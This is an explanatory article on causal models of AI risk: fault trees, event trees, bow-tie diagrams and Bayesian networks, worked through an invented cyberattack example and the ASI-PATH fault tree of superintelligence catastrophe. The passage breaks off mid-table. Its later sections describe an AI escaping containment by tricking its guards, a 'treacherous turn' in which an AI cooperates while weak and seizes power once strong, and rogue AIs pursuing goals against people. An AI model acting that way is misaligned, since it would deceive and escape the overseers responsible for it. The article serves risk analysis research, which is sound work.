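# How causal models of AI risk separate direct failures from upstream conditions

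## What these models are and where they come from

A causal model of AI risk breaks a catastrophe into separate events and shows which events lead to others. The published models draw mainly on fault trees, event trees, bow-tie diagrams and Bayesian networks, which engineers, statisticians and decision analysts developed for other purposes. Analysts build these models to find out which failures depend on one another and to estimate how likely the catastrophe is. They also compare actions by changing part of a model, such as the length of the testing period, and seeing how the estimate changes.

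*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into scenario building, which lays out the steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps. The paper treats a score on a test of dangerous abilities as an input to a risk model rather than an estimate of risk, because the score measures a source of risk.

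All four forms can describe the following case, whose numbers are invented. A developer shortens the testing of a new AI system because it fears that a competitor will release first. The system can help a user carry out a serious cyberattack, but the testers miss this ability and the developer releases the system. A filter that should block dangerous requests then fails, and an attack succeeds.

### Fault trees

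A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome, the top event, and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Here the top event is a serious attack carried out with the help of the released system. Gates connect the top event to the events below it. An AND gate's output occurs only if all its inputs occur, while an OR gate's output occurs if at least one does. An AND gate directly under the top event joins three events: the system has the dangerous ability, testing misses it, and the filter fails. The second event has an OR gate under it, because testing can miss the ability through lack of time or a flaw in the test.

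If the inputs are independent, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate multiplies the probabilities that each input does not happen, then subtracts the result from one. Suppose that testing misses the ability for lack of time with probability 0.2 and through a flawed test with probability 0.1. Testing avoids both problems with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so it fails with probability 0.28. Adding 0.2 and 0.1 would give 0.30, because it double-counts the cases in which both problems occur. If the system has the dangerous ability with probability 0.1 and the filter fails with probability 0.05, the top event has probability 0.1 × 0.28 × 0.05 = 0.0014, or 14 in 10,000.

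Even without numbers, engineers can use the tree to find its minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of events that are enough to cause the top event. This tree has two, one for each way testing can fail. Both include the filter's failure, so a perfect filter would prevent the top event as the tree is drawn. With a flawless test, the top event could still happen if the filter failed and the testers ran out of time.

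Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, a training text from the US nuclear regulator, warn that a fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst finds most credible for one chosen top event. They also explain that the inputs of an AND gate together cause its output, while each input of an OR gate is a more specific description of the output, not a cause of it. This distinction affects where a tree can include anything as diffuse as competition between firms. If an OR gate's output is "testing misses the ability", then "testing misses the ability for lack of time" can go directly below it, but "a competitor is about to release" cannot, because it does not describe a way of missing the ability.

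The handbook represents circumstances with an INHIBIT gate, through which an input produces the output only while a stated condition holds. One of its examples is a chemical reaction that goes to completion only in the presence of a catalyst. Without the catalyst, the output does not occur, whereas pressure to release early usually just makes a failure more probable.

### Event trees

An event tree runs the other way. It begins with one initiating event and follows it forward through the success or failure of each barrier, a barrier being any measure meant to stop the path. In the example, the initiating event is the completion of a system with the dangerous ability, at probability 0.1. At the first fork testing either catches the ability or misses it, and at the second the filter either holds or fails. Multiplication along each branch gives the probability of its end point:

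- testing catches the ability before release: 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.072
- the developer releases the system and the filter holds: 0.1 × 0.28 × 0.95 = 0.0266
- the developer releases the system and the filter fails: 0.1 × 0.28 × 0.05 = 0.0014

The three add up to the 0.1 at the start, and the last matches the fault tree's result because both diagrams describe the same events. The event tree also shows the near misses, which outnumber the attacks here by 19 to 1.

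Every number after the first is a probability *given* everything that has already happened on the branch. The 0.05 therefore has to apply to filters on systems that testing has already failed to catch. If the people who overlooked the ability also designed the filter, they probably did not design it to block that ability, so 0.05 may be far too low.

### Conditional probability and independence

The conditional probability of A given B is the share of cases with B in which A also occurs: P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). In a hypothetical set of 100 projects, each has produced a system with the dangerous ability. In 60 of them the developer is under strong competitive pressure, and testing misses the ability in 24 of those 60. It misses the ability in 4 of the other 40. Testing thus fails in 28 of the 100 projects, but the probability of failure is 24/60 = 0.4 given strong pressure and 4/40 =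 0.1 without it. The order of the terms matters, since the probability of strong pressure given a testing failure is 24/28, or about 0.86.

Two events are independent if knowing about one doesn't change the probability of the other. P(A and B) equals P(A) × P(B) only when A and B are independent. Pressure and failed testing are not independent, because they occur together in 24 of the 100 projects, a probability of 0.24, while multiplying their separate probabilities (0.6 × 0.28) gives 0.168. For an AND gate with dependent inputs, Vesely and colleagues tell the analyst to define the second input as "B given A", so that the product becomes P(A) × P(B | A). Treating dependent inputs as independent can produce a large error when one condition, called a common cause, makes several failures more likely to occur together.

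### Bow-tie diagrams

A bow-tie diagram puts the top event in the middle, threats that could bring it about on the left and its consequences on the right, with barriers along the paths. *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a guide from the Center for Chemical Process Safety and the Energy Institute, defines the top event as the loss of control over a hazard. In the example, the hazard is the dangerous ability, and control over it is lost at release, so the release goes in the middle. The threat on the left is that training produces an ability nobody has noticed, and testing is the barrier against it. The attack is a consequence on the right, and the filter is the barrier between it and the release.

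The shortened schedule would appear in this diagram as what CCPS and EI call a "degradation factor", something that weakens a particular barrier. It would be attached to the testing barrier, perhaps with a rule on minimum testing time as the "degradation control" that counteracts it.

A bow-tie looks much like a fault tree turned on its side and joined to an event tree, but the guide lists several differences. Bow-ties are qualitative, and they leave out the branches that end safely. They also don't show gates, although the same logic is implied. Separate threats act as inputs to an OR gate, and each barrier stands for an AND of "something challenges the barrier" and "the barrier fails". Bow-ties omit the calculations, but plant staff and managers can read them without training in probability. The guide warns that a diagram crowded with barriers that don't apply, or that share a fault, can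 give a false sense of security.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a graph without loops in which each node is a variable and each arrow runs from a "parent" to a variable that depends on it. Every variable has a conditional probability table, which lists its probabilities for each combination of its parents' values. In the example, an arrow runs from competitive pressure to failed testing, and arrows run to the attack from the dangerous ability, failed testing and the failure of the filter. The table for failed testing gives a probability of 0.4 under pressure and 0.1 without it. If pressure has probability 0.6, testing fails with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28, as before.

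The probability of any complete story is the product of each variable's probability given its parents:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

A missing arrow is therefore also a claim. Leaving out the arrow from pressure to the filter means assuming that the filter is equally reliable whether or not the developer is in a hurry, which a critic might well dispute.

The attack still has probability 0.0014 overall, but the network also shows that its probability is 0.002 under competitive pressure and 0.0005 without it. The fault tree's 0.2 for lack of time is an average over both conditions. Testers would run out of time at that average rate if they did so in one project in three under pressure and never otherwise, but a reader of the tree alone could not tell how much of the 0.2 was due to competition.

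An analyst can also reason backwards along the arrows. Learning that testing has missed a dangerous ability should raise the analyst's probability of pressure from 0.6 to 0.86. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) count this updating among the method's main attractions for AI, because results from benchmarks, deliberate attacks by testers and real incidents can all refine the estimate. They also say that one of the main difficulties is how many numbers the method requires. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no parents needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 conditional probabilities, and experts struggle to supply even a few good ones.

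### From reactors to decision analysis

Causal models of AI risk descend from a study of nuclear power, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). It took event trees and fault trees from the US Department of Defense and NASA and applied them to the water-cooled reactors then in commercial use. Jackson and colleagues call it the first large-scale application of either method to catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, he proposed in 1972 to calculate and combine probabilities over innumerable chains of component failures.

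Rasmussen's team had to estimate the risk because none of the roughly 50 commercial plants running in the United States had had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity. The team used event trees to lay out thousands of accident paths from an initial failure, and fault trees to find the probability that each safety system along a path would fail. They had data on pumps, valves and operator errors, even where nobody had seen the whole system fail. They estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. The industry had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt, which would have been nearly as likely if the true rate were ten times higher.

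The study's numbers drew heavy criticism. In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis, who praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected to the confident tone of the executive summary, which the commission then disavowed. *The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission's short history of the project by its historian, Thomas Wellock, describes what followed. Within about two months, in 1979, a small loss of coolant and operator error destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island. The original study had named both as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. One accident could not confirm a rate of one in 20,000, but it supported the study's account of how a meltdown could happen, and regulators gradually returned to the method.

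Bow-tie diagrams originated at the British chemical company ICI. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' history *ICI's Chemical Engineers and their Colleagues* credits them to David Gill, whom a colleague remembers presenting the technique on a company course in 1975. The diagrams were not widely used for major hazards before the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988, according to The Chemical Engineer's *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams*. Shell was the first major company to adopt them throughout its business.

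Decision analysts meanwhile had their own network, the influence diagram, which Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date to the mid-1970s, when it replaced cumbersome decision trees. In today's terms, it is a Bayesian network with chance nodes for uncertain quantities, decision nodes for choices, and a measure of how good the outcomes are. The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out Bayesian networks in a 1988 book as a practical tool for machines that must reason from uncertain beliefs. Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, later argued that influence diagrams had little influence on automated reasoning research because they lacked a formal basis for tasks such as encoding independence explicitly and making inferences efficiently.

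### Why AI is a harder object than a reactor

Rasmussen's team conceded that they could not prove their list of accidents was complete, but they had a good argument that it nearly was. They knew where the radioactivity in a nuclear plant was and that a large release required the fuel to melt, and they understood the physics of melting. Nobody can identify a comparable step that every serious AI accident must pass through. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, observe that general-purpose systems operate in open-ended environments, where analysts cannot specify and bound the possible failures in advance. Language models can also fail in ways that hide the error in their output.

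An AI analyst cannot easily reason from known parts to an unknown whole. Touzet and colleagues stress that developers "grow" current AI systems by optimisation over large amounts of data, rather than assembling them from components they have designed and understand. Developers therefore have no blueprint from which to predict behaviour. There is too little historical data to make up for this, and good behaviour in a laboratory is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere. One response, described by Jackson and colleagues, is to report broad bands of risk with the assumptions stated, instead of single probabilities derived from failure data.

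People also react to published risk estimates, whereas a pump fails at the same rate whatever an analyst publishes about it. A developer who reads that a filter stops 95 per cent of dangerous requests may feel free to shorten testing further, and an attacker has every reason to look for the other 5 per cent. Either reaction can make the estimate wrong, even if it was right when it was published.

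*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. Koessler and Schuett suspect that fault trees and event trees may be too simple on their own to give deep insight into AI catastrophes, which they argue involve interacting technical, economic and political factors as well as failures of single components. They still expect variations of the trees to be useful, and they recommend bow-ties. Their objection is weaker against Bayesian networks, which can represent an economic or political condition as its own node. But a network without loops cannot directly represent two developers who each speed up because the other does.

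## How a diagram distinguishes direct failures from upstream conditions

In the cyberattack example, competitive pressure and a failed filter seem to be different sorts of cause. The filter's failure is a direct failure, an event that itself produces the harm. Competitive pressure is an upstream condition, a circumstance that changes how likely direct failures are. But a Bayesian network represents both as nodes with outgoing arrows, so an analyst needs a criterion to distinguish them. Any sensible criterion should classify weak regulation and racing between developers as upstream, at least for this attack. It is harder to classify the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that let anyone with a copy run the model.

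### Distance and reach

The number of arrows between a cause and the top event does not reliably separate direct failures from upstream conditions, because it depends on how finely the analyst divides the story. In the network for the cyberattack, the filter's failure is one arrow away and competitive pressure is two. Adding a node for "days available for testing" moves competitive pressure to three arrows away, although nothing in the world has changed. Adding a node for "the attacker receives working instructions" puts the filter's failure two arrows away, as far as competitive pressure was originally. Theft could be one arrow from the attack or several, since the thief must also find computers, set up the model and choose a target.

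The number of failures a cause affects indicates how important it is, but not whether it is upstream. Racing affects several, since it can shorten testing, rush the work on the filter and take money away from security. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses a similar idea to set research priorities, in which a problem counts as more important if it greatly influences many ways of failing, not just one. But a legal minimum for testing time is upstream even though it affects only one barrier. A theft can defeat several barriers at once, because the thief can run the model without the filter even if the testers caught the ability and the developer never released the system. Counting failures would therefore make the theft look more upstream than the law.

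### Screening off

A better criterion is whether the condition still tells an analyst anything about the outcome once the analyst knows about the direct failures. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the term "screening off" for this relationship in a book published in 1956. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* defines it, C screens off A from E if

P(E | A and C) = P(E | C).

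Once C is certain, learning A doesn't change the probability of E. The entry's example assumes that unprotected sex causes AIDS only by causing HIV infection. On that assumption, people who caught HIV through sex are no more likely to develop AIDS than people who caught it some other way.

The numbers from the cyberattack show how the test works for racing. Take only the projects whose system has the dangerous ability.

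1. Before the analyst knows how testing went, pressure matters a great deal. With the earlier probabilities for failed testing and a failed filter, the attack has probability 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 under pressure and 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 without it.
2. Suppose the analyst learns that testing missed the ability. Only the filter now stands in the way, so the attack has probability 0.05 with or without pressure.
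3. Suppose instead that testing caught the ability. The developer doesn't release the system, and the probability is zero with or without pressure.

Pressure quadruples the risk of an attack when the test result is unknown, but makes no difference once the result is known. The test result therefore screens off pressure from the attack, so pressure is an upstream condition.

This follows from a general rule, the causal Markov condition. *Bell's local causality is a d-separation criterion* (2019), a paper on the foundations of quantum physics, states that a variable, given its parents, is independent of everything that is not downstream of it. In a finished network, an upstream condition with no direct arrow to the outcome therefore passes the test automatically if the analyst conditions on all the outcome's parents. The test is more useful while the analyst is still deciding which arrows to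 draw. If hurried developers also build worse filters, which fail with probability 0.06 instead of 0.02, pressure still matters after testing has failed, unless the analyst also knows whether the filter failed.

Regulation passes in the same way if all it does is lengthen testing. If the law also makes power companies defend their networks better, an attack might fail even after the filter has let the request through, and the developer's failures alone no longer screen off regulation. The analyst can repair this by adding "the power company's defences fail" as another direct failure. (Some bow-ties draw governance itself as a barrier, so that its failure sits on the path like any other.)

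Theft fails the test. If the filter on the released system holds, the probability of an attack is zero without a theft but above zero with one, because the thief's copy has no filter. Theft therefore needs its own arrow to the attack and is a direct failure on a second path. Poor security is upstream of the theft, and racing may be upstream of the poor security.

### When a condition stays informative without acting directly

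If racing still predicts the outcome after accounting for all the known failures, it may affect the outcome directly and need its own arrow, but there are other explanations.

The description of the failure may be too coarse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Wesley Salmon's example of a pool shot in which two balls are lined up so that if one goes into a pocket, so does the other. Knowing that the balls collided doesn't screen off one result from the other, but knowing the exact angle does. "Testing missed the ability" could also be too coarse. Perhaps unhurried testers miss only marginal abilities while hurried ones miss glaring ones. Pressure would then predict an attack even when we know that testing missed the ability, though pressure acts only through testing. Recording how badly testing failed would fix this.

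Learning about a common effect can also create a connection between its causes, as *Bell's local causality is a d-separation criterion* explains. Suppose, as before, that testers run out of time only under pressure, in a third of those projects, and that the test is flawed with probability 0.1. If testing failed without pressure, the test must have been flawed. If it failed under pressure, the probability of a flaw is only 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Now suppose that the person who wrote the test also designed the filter, so the misunderstanding of the ability that made the test flawed also makes the filter more likely to fail. The filter fails with probability 0.2 if the test is flawed and 0.02 otherwise. After a failed test, the attack has probability 0.2 without pressure but only 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.065 with it. Pressure appears to protect against the attack, although its only effect is to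 cause more failed tests. This apparent protection disappears if we also condition on the filter's failure.

A common cause missing from the diagram is harder to handle. Hostility between two countries could make their companies race and also make each government more willing to attack the other. Even if the analyst knows that every safeguard has failed, news of intense racing would still be evidence that one of the governments is willing to exploit the failures. Slowing the race would not reduce that willingness if the hostility continued.

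An arrow therefore has to represent a causal effect, not just a leftover correlation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first changes the second for at least one way of fixing all the other variables in the model. In the entry's example of a gas grill, turning up the gas raises the flame if somebody presses the igniter. The gas makes no difference when the igniter is off, but the arrow from gas to flame stays because one setting in which the gas matters is enough.

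### Racing without a technical failure

So far racing has counted as an upstream condition because the top event was an attack that needed a dangerous ability, a missed warning and a way past the filter. Suppose the top event is instead that people permanently lose control over their future. Hendrycks and Mazeika call one way this could happen "enfeeblement". AI systems do more and more work faster and more cheaply than people, and organisations voluntarily hand over control to them to keep up. People lose their economic role and then their reasons to acquire knowledge or skills. This can happen even if no filter fails and every system does exactly what its owner asked.

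Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces another such route, from an AI race to tension between states and then to war. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which draws arguments about AI as a network, has a separate outcome called "Extreme Moloch" for competition that destroys what people value. For top events like these,

P(outcome | no technical failure, intense racing) > P(outcome | no technical failure, little racing).

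If that inequality holds when the analyst changes only racing, then racing has its own arrow to the outcome and is a direct cause. It is also an upstream condition, because it can still shorten tests and weaken security on the other paths.

Racing never harms anyone by itself, since somebody still has to hand over the decisions or start the war. A node for that step would screen off racing again, but the new node isn't a technical failure either. However many steps the analyst adds, perfect testing, filters and security would still leave open a path from racing to the outcome. An analyst who lists only technical failures and then calls racing upstream omits that path.

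### Where published accounts draw the line

Hendrycks and Mazeika separate direct from diffuse effects in a questionnaire for researchers who want to explain how their work reduces extreme risks. Researchers first identify the hazards or failures their work affects directly, then the contributing factors it affects diffusely. The diffuse factors include competition pressures, "rules and regulations", safety culture and incentives. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to get credit for work on these factors, and argue that demanding a direct link to a failure wrongly excludes remote and indirect causes.

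However, the paper's list of diffuse factors also includes redundancy, interlocks and fail-safes, and a fault tree would usually treat the failure of a fail-safe as a direct failure. Enfeeblement is on the direct list, although it is closer to an outcome than to a fault. The distinction between direct and diffuse factors is a reasonable way to sort research projects, but it does not sort factors by which ones screen off others. A separate classification by scale lists model theft and competitive pressures that undervalue safety as "operational" risks to one organisation, and an AI arms race as a risk at the level of institutions and society.

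A year later Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, listed AI races among four "proximate causes" of catastrophe:

- malicious use, the intentional cause
- AI races, the environmental or structural cause
- organisational risks, the accidental cause
- rogue AIs, meaning systems that pursue goals against people's interests, the internal cause

A proximate cause is normally the one next to the effect, and distal causes lie further back. Yet in one of the same paper's examples, a race leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its systems leaks, and someone with bad intentions uses it. Racing is a very distal cause there. The label "proximate" fits racing better where the paper describes competitors rushing to give AI systems the power to make decisions, which resembles enfeeblement.

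Both uses are defensible, but together they make the four categories overlap, so their risks can't safely be added up. If a system leaks from a company that was rushing to compete and someone uses it in an attack, the attack belongs under races, organisational risks and malicious use. A reader who estimated each category separately and summed the results would count it three times.

The word "directly" in a company's policy can determine which catastrophes the policy covers. AI companies publish safety frameworks that link a model's dangerous abilities to the precautions it requires. The first version of Anthropic's framework, published in 2023, defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have happened without it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objects that this definition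 overlooks indirect and contributing causes. In one of her examples, the development of an advanced model sets off an international arms race, which then contributes to a conflict. The conflict might well meet the requirement that it would not have happened without the model, since there might otherwise have been no race, but the model did not directly cause it. Racing also comes after the model in her example, whereas in the cyberattack it came before the testing.

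A catastrophe should still count as one when its cause is hard to measure, and that cause should be assessed by other means. The narrow definition does have some merit, because direct failures are easier to test for. A company can test whether its model helps with a cyberattack, but it has no comparable test for whether the model will start an arms race. Kasirzadeh suggests simulating complex causal chains, but concedes that predicting indirect effects over the long term would be enormously complex.

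Chin's scheme describes each risk with a hazard, an event and a consequence. For cyberattacks, the hazard is a model with offensive abilities, the event is the attack, and the consequences include damage to critical infrastructure. For war, the hazard is a "destabilized geopolitical environment", and almost any event could set it off. The race to develop AI is now the source of the hazard rather than a background condition. Chin classes war as a second-order effect because it results from this competition, not from the use of a system. He acknowledges that separating hazards from other sources of risk is partly subjective. He says he chose abilities as the hazard where he could because they can be used for good or harm and because developers already test for them.

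### The choice of top event

Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of outcome. For a security team, the top event might be that a copy of the weights leaves the company's control. Theft is then one form of the top event, and a stolen password could be a direct failure. When the top event is a cyberattack, the theft becomes a direct failure and the stolen password becomes an upstream condition. In the previous section's bow-tie, the top event was the release of the system, so the filter was to the right of it and the filter's failure could not have caused the release.

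*Causal Models* notes that directness depends on which variables the model includes, so one variable may be a direct cause of another until somebody adds a step between them. "Direct" and "upstream" therefore describe a cause's position in a particular diagram, not its importance or blame. The upstream condition in the cyberattack, for example, multiplied the risk by four.

The dependencies that a diagram asserts do not change with the choice of boxes. Inserting "days available for testing" between pressure and failed testing should leave the probability of an attack the same, both with pressure and without it. If two analysts disagree about those probabilities, or about whether a rushed developer builds a worse filter, they have a factual disagreement that choosing different boxes cannot resolve.

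People who disagree about whether racing is a direct cause can likewise ask whether more intense racing would still make the outcome more likely if every technical safeguard worked. That question has an answer once they specify the outcome and the safeguards, although nobody can run the experiment.

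## Fault trees of AI catastrophe

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) presents ASI-PATH, an early fault tree of AI catastrophe. Its top event is a global catastrophe, such as human extinction, which is far larger than the cyberattack in the earlier example. In its scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. A "takeoff" follows, in which each system produces a more intelligent one, until the result is an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The ASI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for enough power to dominate the world, and uses it to cause the catastrophe.

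The top event is that catastrophe. Losing control to an ASI doesn't count by itself, because an ASI with a decisive advantage might still behave well. Barrett and Baum take this position only as a starting point and acknowledge that others may disagree. Anyone who regards the loss of control itself as the catastrophe needs a different top event and could drop half the tree.

### The six conditions

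An AND gate under the top event joins two branches. In one, an ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage, which requires three conditions:

- takeoff to superintelligence is possible
- someone creates a seed AI
- containment fails

In the other branch the ASI acts unsafely, which requires three more:

- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail
- the AI does not make its own goals safe
- nothing deters the ASI from acting unsafely

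In the tree as drawn, the top event requires all six conditions, but not all of them are failures that a safety engineer could prevent. Whether takeoff is possible is a fact about the world, and some scholars cited by Barrett and Baum doubt that humans could ever build such a system. Bostrom argues that nobody could deter an ASI with a decisive advantage. The clearest direct failures are failures of containment and of human attempts to give the AI safe goals, and the tree breaks both down further.

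It also breaks down how a seed AI could be created. An OR gate allows for a new design, a complete software copy of a human brain, or some other kind of seed AI. The brain copy needs its own AND gate, because researchers would have to scan a brain, translate the scan into digital form and then run the simulation.

### Minimal cut sets of the containment branch

In ASI-PATH, containment means any measure that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive advantage. Takeoff limits keep the AI from becoming superintelligent, and superintelligence containment restrains it afterwards. A takeoff may be hard, leaving people no time to intervene, or soft, leaving them some. In both cases the AI could advance through more hardware, faster hardware or smarter software, so takeoff limits can fail in six ways. Superintelligence containment can fail in two ways: the developers may not use any, or the AI may escape,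 perhaps by tricking the people who guard it.

Barrett and Baum describe the gate between these two parts inconsistently. They write that containment fails if takeoff limits fail "or" superintelligence containment fails, but then explain this to mean that a seed AI takes off "and" nothing contains the resulting ASI. The minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of failures that are enough to cause the event above them, depend on which word is right.

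With an AND gate, every minimal cut set pairs one of six kinds of takeoff with one of two failures of superintelligence containment, which makes 12 sets. One is "the AI rapidly develops smarter software, and the ASI escapes". Another is "the AI gradually acquires more hardware, and the developers use no superintelligence containment". The AND gate makes better sense, because with an OR gate each of the eight bottom events would be a minimal cut set by itself. A takeoff would then count as failed containment even if the ASI never left a sealed laboratory, which contradicts the definition of containment.

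On that reading, a perfect safeguard against escape would eliminate only six of the twelve cut sets. In the other six, the developers never tried to contain the ASI. Barrett and Baum suggest that developers might lack the means, think containment would not work or want the ASI to gain the advantage. These six sets therefore include the developers' decision or lack of means rather than a device failure.

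A minimal cut set for the whole tree combines one of the twelve pairs with a way of creating a seed AI, enough failures to defeat the human attempts at safe goals, and the three conditions that the tree doesn't break down.

### Failed attempts to make goals safe

The branch on human attempts distinguishes three approaches. Developers could prove mathematically, before launch, that the AI's goals will remain safe. They could instead train the AI towards safe goals during takeoff, using reward and punishment somewhat as parents do with children. A third node covers any other approach. Each approach can fail in five ways:

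- nobody attempts it
- the theory is wrong, as when a developer chooses a goal that turns out to be dangerous
- the developers implement it badly
- an adversary interferes
- something else goes wrong

Each of these can happen before or during takeoff, so the branch has 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 bottom events. If success with any one approach would be enough, an AND gate joins the three approaches, and the branch has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 minimal cut sets. This number depends on how finely Barrett and Baum divided the failures and would rise if they were divided further, so its size is not evidence of danger.

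A hard takeoff makes training during takeoff impossible, so one event in the containment branch can also defeat part of the goal-safety branch.

### Where people and competition enter

ASI-PATH is a fault tree with parts of an influence diagram attached. Five interventions stand beside the tree as decision nodes, with arrows to the events they could make less likely:

- Review boards, which would assess the risks of research projects, point to each way of creating a seed AI and to the use of no superintelligence containment.
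- Encouragement of safety research points to all 30 bottom events in the goal-safety branch.
- Human enhancement, for example through brain-computer interfaces, points to the three kinds of soft takeoff, where people might keep up with the AI.
- Confinement, meaning restrictions built into the AI's hardware or software, points to the ASI's escape.
- Enforcement by other AIs also points to the ASI's escape.

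Barrett and Baum draw separate arrows to the bottom events, instead of a single arrow to "someone creates a seed AI", because an intervention may affect each bottom event differently. For example, a review board might easily spot a large project to build a partly brain-like AI but miss an AI that emerged from networks already in use.

Barrett and Baum discuss competition between projects in the text, but none of the nodes they describe represents competition itself. They mention a race as a reason to launch early, which would favour training during takeoff over mathematical proof, because proofs take time. They also name a competing team as a possible adversary. A companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (Barrett and Baum, 2017), lists an arms race among the potentially important factors, but its simpler tree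 has only four conditions: an ASI is possible, someone builds it, it gains a decisive advantage, and it acts unsafely.

Influence diagrams allow chance nodes, so competition could have been placed beside the tree too, with arrows to "nobody attempts it" and "the developers use no superintelligence containment". The interventions have nodes because someone might choose them. The published tree has no place for conditions such as the intensity of a race, which no single developer or government chooses.

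Even with the node added, the tree's logic wouldn't determine whether racing makes the catastrophe more likely, because racing could reduce the risk in one part of the tree and increase it in another. Barrett and Baum cite arguments that an earlier seed AI would probably take off more slowly, because it would have less powerful hardware and software. A slower takeoff is easier to contain. But an earlier launch leaves less time to design safe goals, and a hurried developer might skip containment altogether.

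### Gates of uncertain type and "other" nodes

Barrett and Baum offer a second version of the goal-safety branch, which lists safety measures instead of kinds of failure. Developers could build four kinds of measure into the seed AI before launch: safe goals, stable goals, openness to later training, and anything else that helps. They could also take measures during takeoff. Two gates in this version are labeled "AND/OR?" because nobody knows whether AND or OR is right.

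One of these gates joins the four built-in measures. If any one of them is enough for safety, the attempt fails only when all four fail, so the gate is an AND. For instance, an AI that is open to training may not need safe goals at launch. If safety requires all four, the attempt fails when any one of them fails, so the gate is an OR. For example, safe goals may be useless if they don't stay the same as the AI changes. The same reasoning applies to the other uncertain gate, which joins the built-in measures to those taken during takeoff.

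The choice can matter more than the probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four built-in measures fails with probability 0.5, that the measures during takeoff also fail with probability 0.5, and that all the failures are independent.

| Gate among the built-in measures | Gate between built-in measures and those during takeoff | Probability that the attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
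| AND | AND | 0.03 |
| OR | AND | 0.47 |
| AND | OR | 0.53 |
| OR | OR | 0.97 |

Barrett and Baum suggest that an analyst could assign a probability to each combination of gates. Equal weights here would give an average of 0.5, which describes none of the extreme cases well. Reporting only the average would hide that the answer depends almost entirely on an unanswered question about what safe goals require, which Barrett and Baum call one of the key uncertainties.

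The tree also has catch-all nodes for other seed AIs, other new designs, other approaches to safe goals and so on. These make the OR gates complete by definition, even though the list of known causes is incomplete. An analyst has little basis for estimating the probability of "other failure", and an engineer cannot design a safeguard against it. Barrett and Baum describe no such node in the containment branch, so a thief copying an AI out of confinement would have to count as an "escape".

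A catch-all node can only add more ways for the event above it to happen. Enfeeblement, in which people gradually hand over control to AI systems that work as intended, cannot go under "other seed AI" because it can happen without a seed AI or a takeoff.

### What the tree shows without probabilities

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because many of the quantities were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. The fault tree still shows which combinations of events are enough to cause the catastrophe and which safeguards fail to block every path to it. Researchers can also use it to identify earlier events to watch for and to say exactly where they disagree.

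Without probabilities, analysts cannot use a fault tree to estimate how likely the catastrophe is or which intervention would reduce the risk most. The size of a cut set, a group of failures that together cause the catastrophe, is a poor guide to its importance. Two independent failures with probability 0.01 each occur together in one case in 10,000, while four with probability 0.5 each occur together in one case in 16. These probabilities would be hard to find even for ordinary safeguards. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), evidence on how well controls work for the most advanced AI systems is severely limited.

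### Locating a disagreement between experts

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, put numbers on the upper part of the tree to compare Bostrom with Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had criticised his arguments. Because the six conditions meet at AND gates, the probability of catastrophe is their product:

P = P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄ × P₅ × P₆

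Three of the six probabilities are that takeoff is possible (P₁), that someone creates a seed AI (P₂) and that nothing deters the ASI (P₆). Baum and colleagues set these to 1 because the dispute was not about them. They matched each of the other three to a point on which the two men disagree.

**Containment fails (P₃).** Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and seizes power once it is strong enough. Goertzel expects an AI with bad values to reveal them before it learns to deceive people, because sustained deception is difficult. Developers could then shut it down or reprogram it.

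**Human attempts at safe goals fail (P₄).** Bostrom argues that because human values are complex, it is easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, than one with human values. Goertzel accepts that human values are harder to learn than most concepts, but does not accept that they are extraordinarily hard for systems that keep getting better at learning complex things.

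**The AI does not make its own goals safe (P₅).** Bostrom expects an AI to protect its present goals because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. Goertzel thinks superintelligent minds may converge on universal values, though he concedes that these might permit many things humans would find abhorrent.

| Condition | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Weight on Bostrom's position |
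|---|---|---|---|
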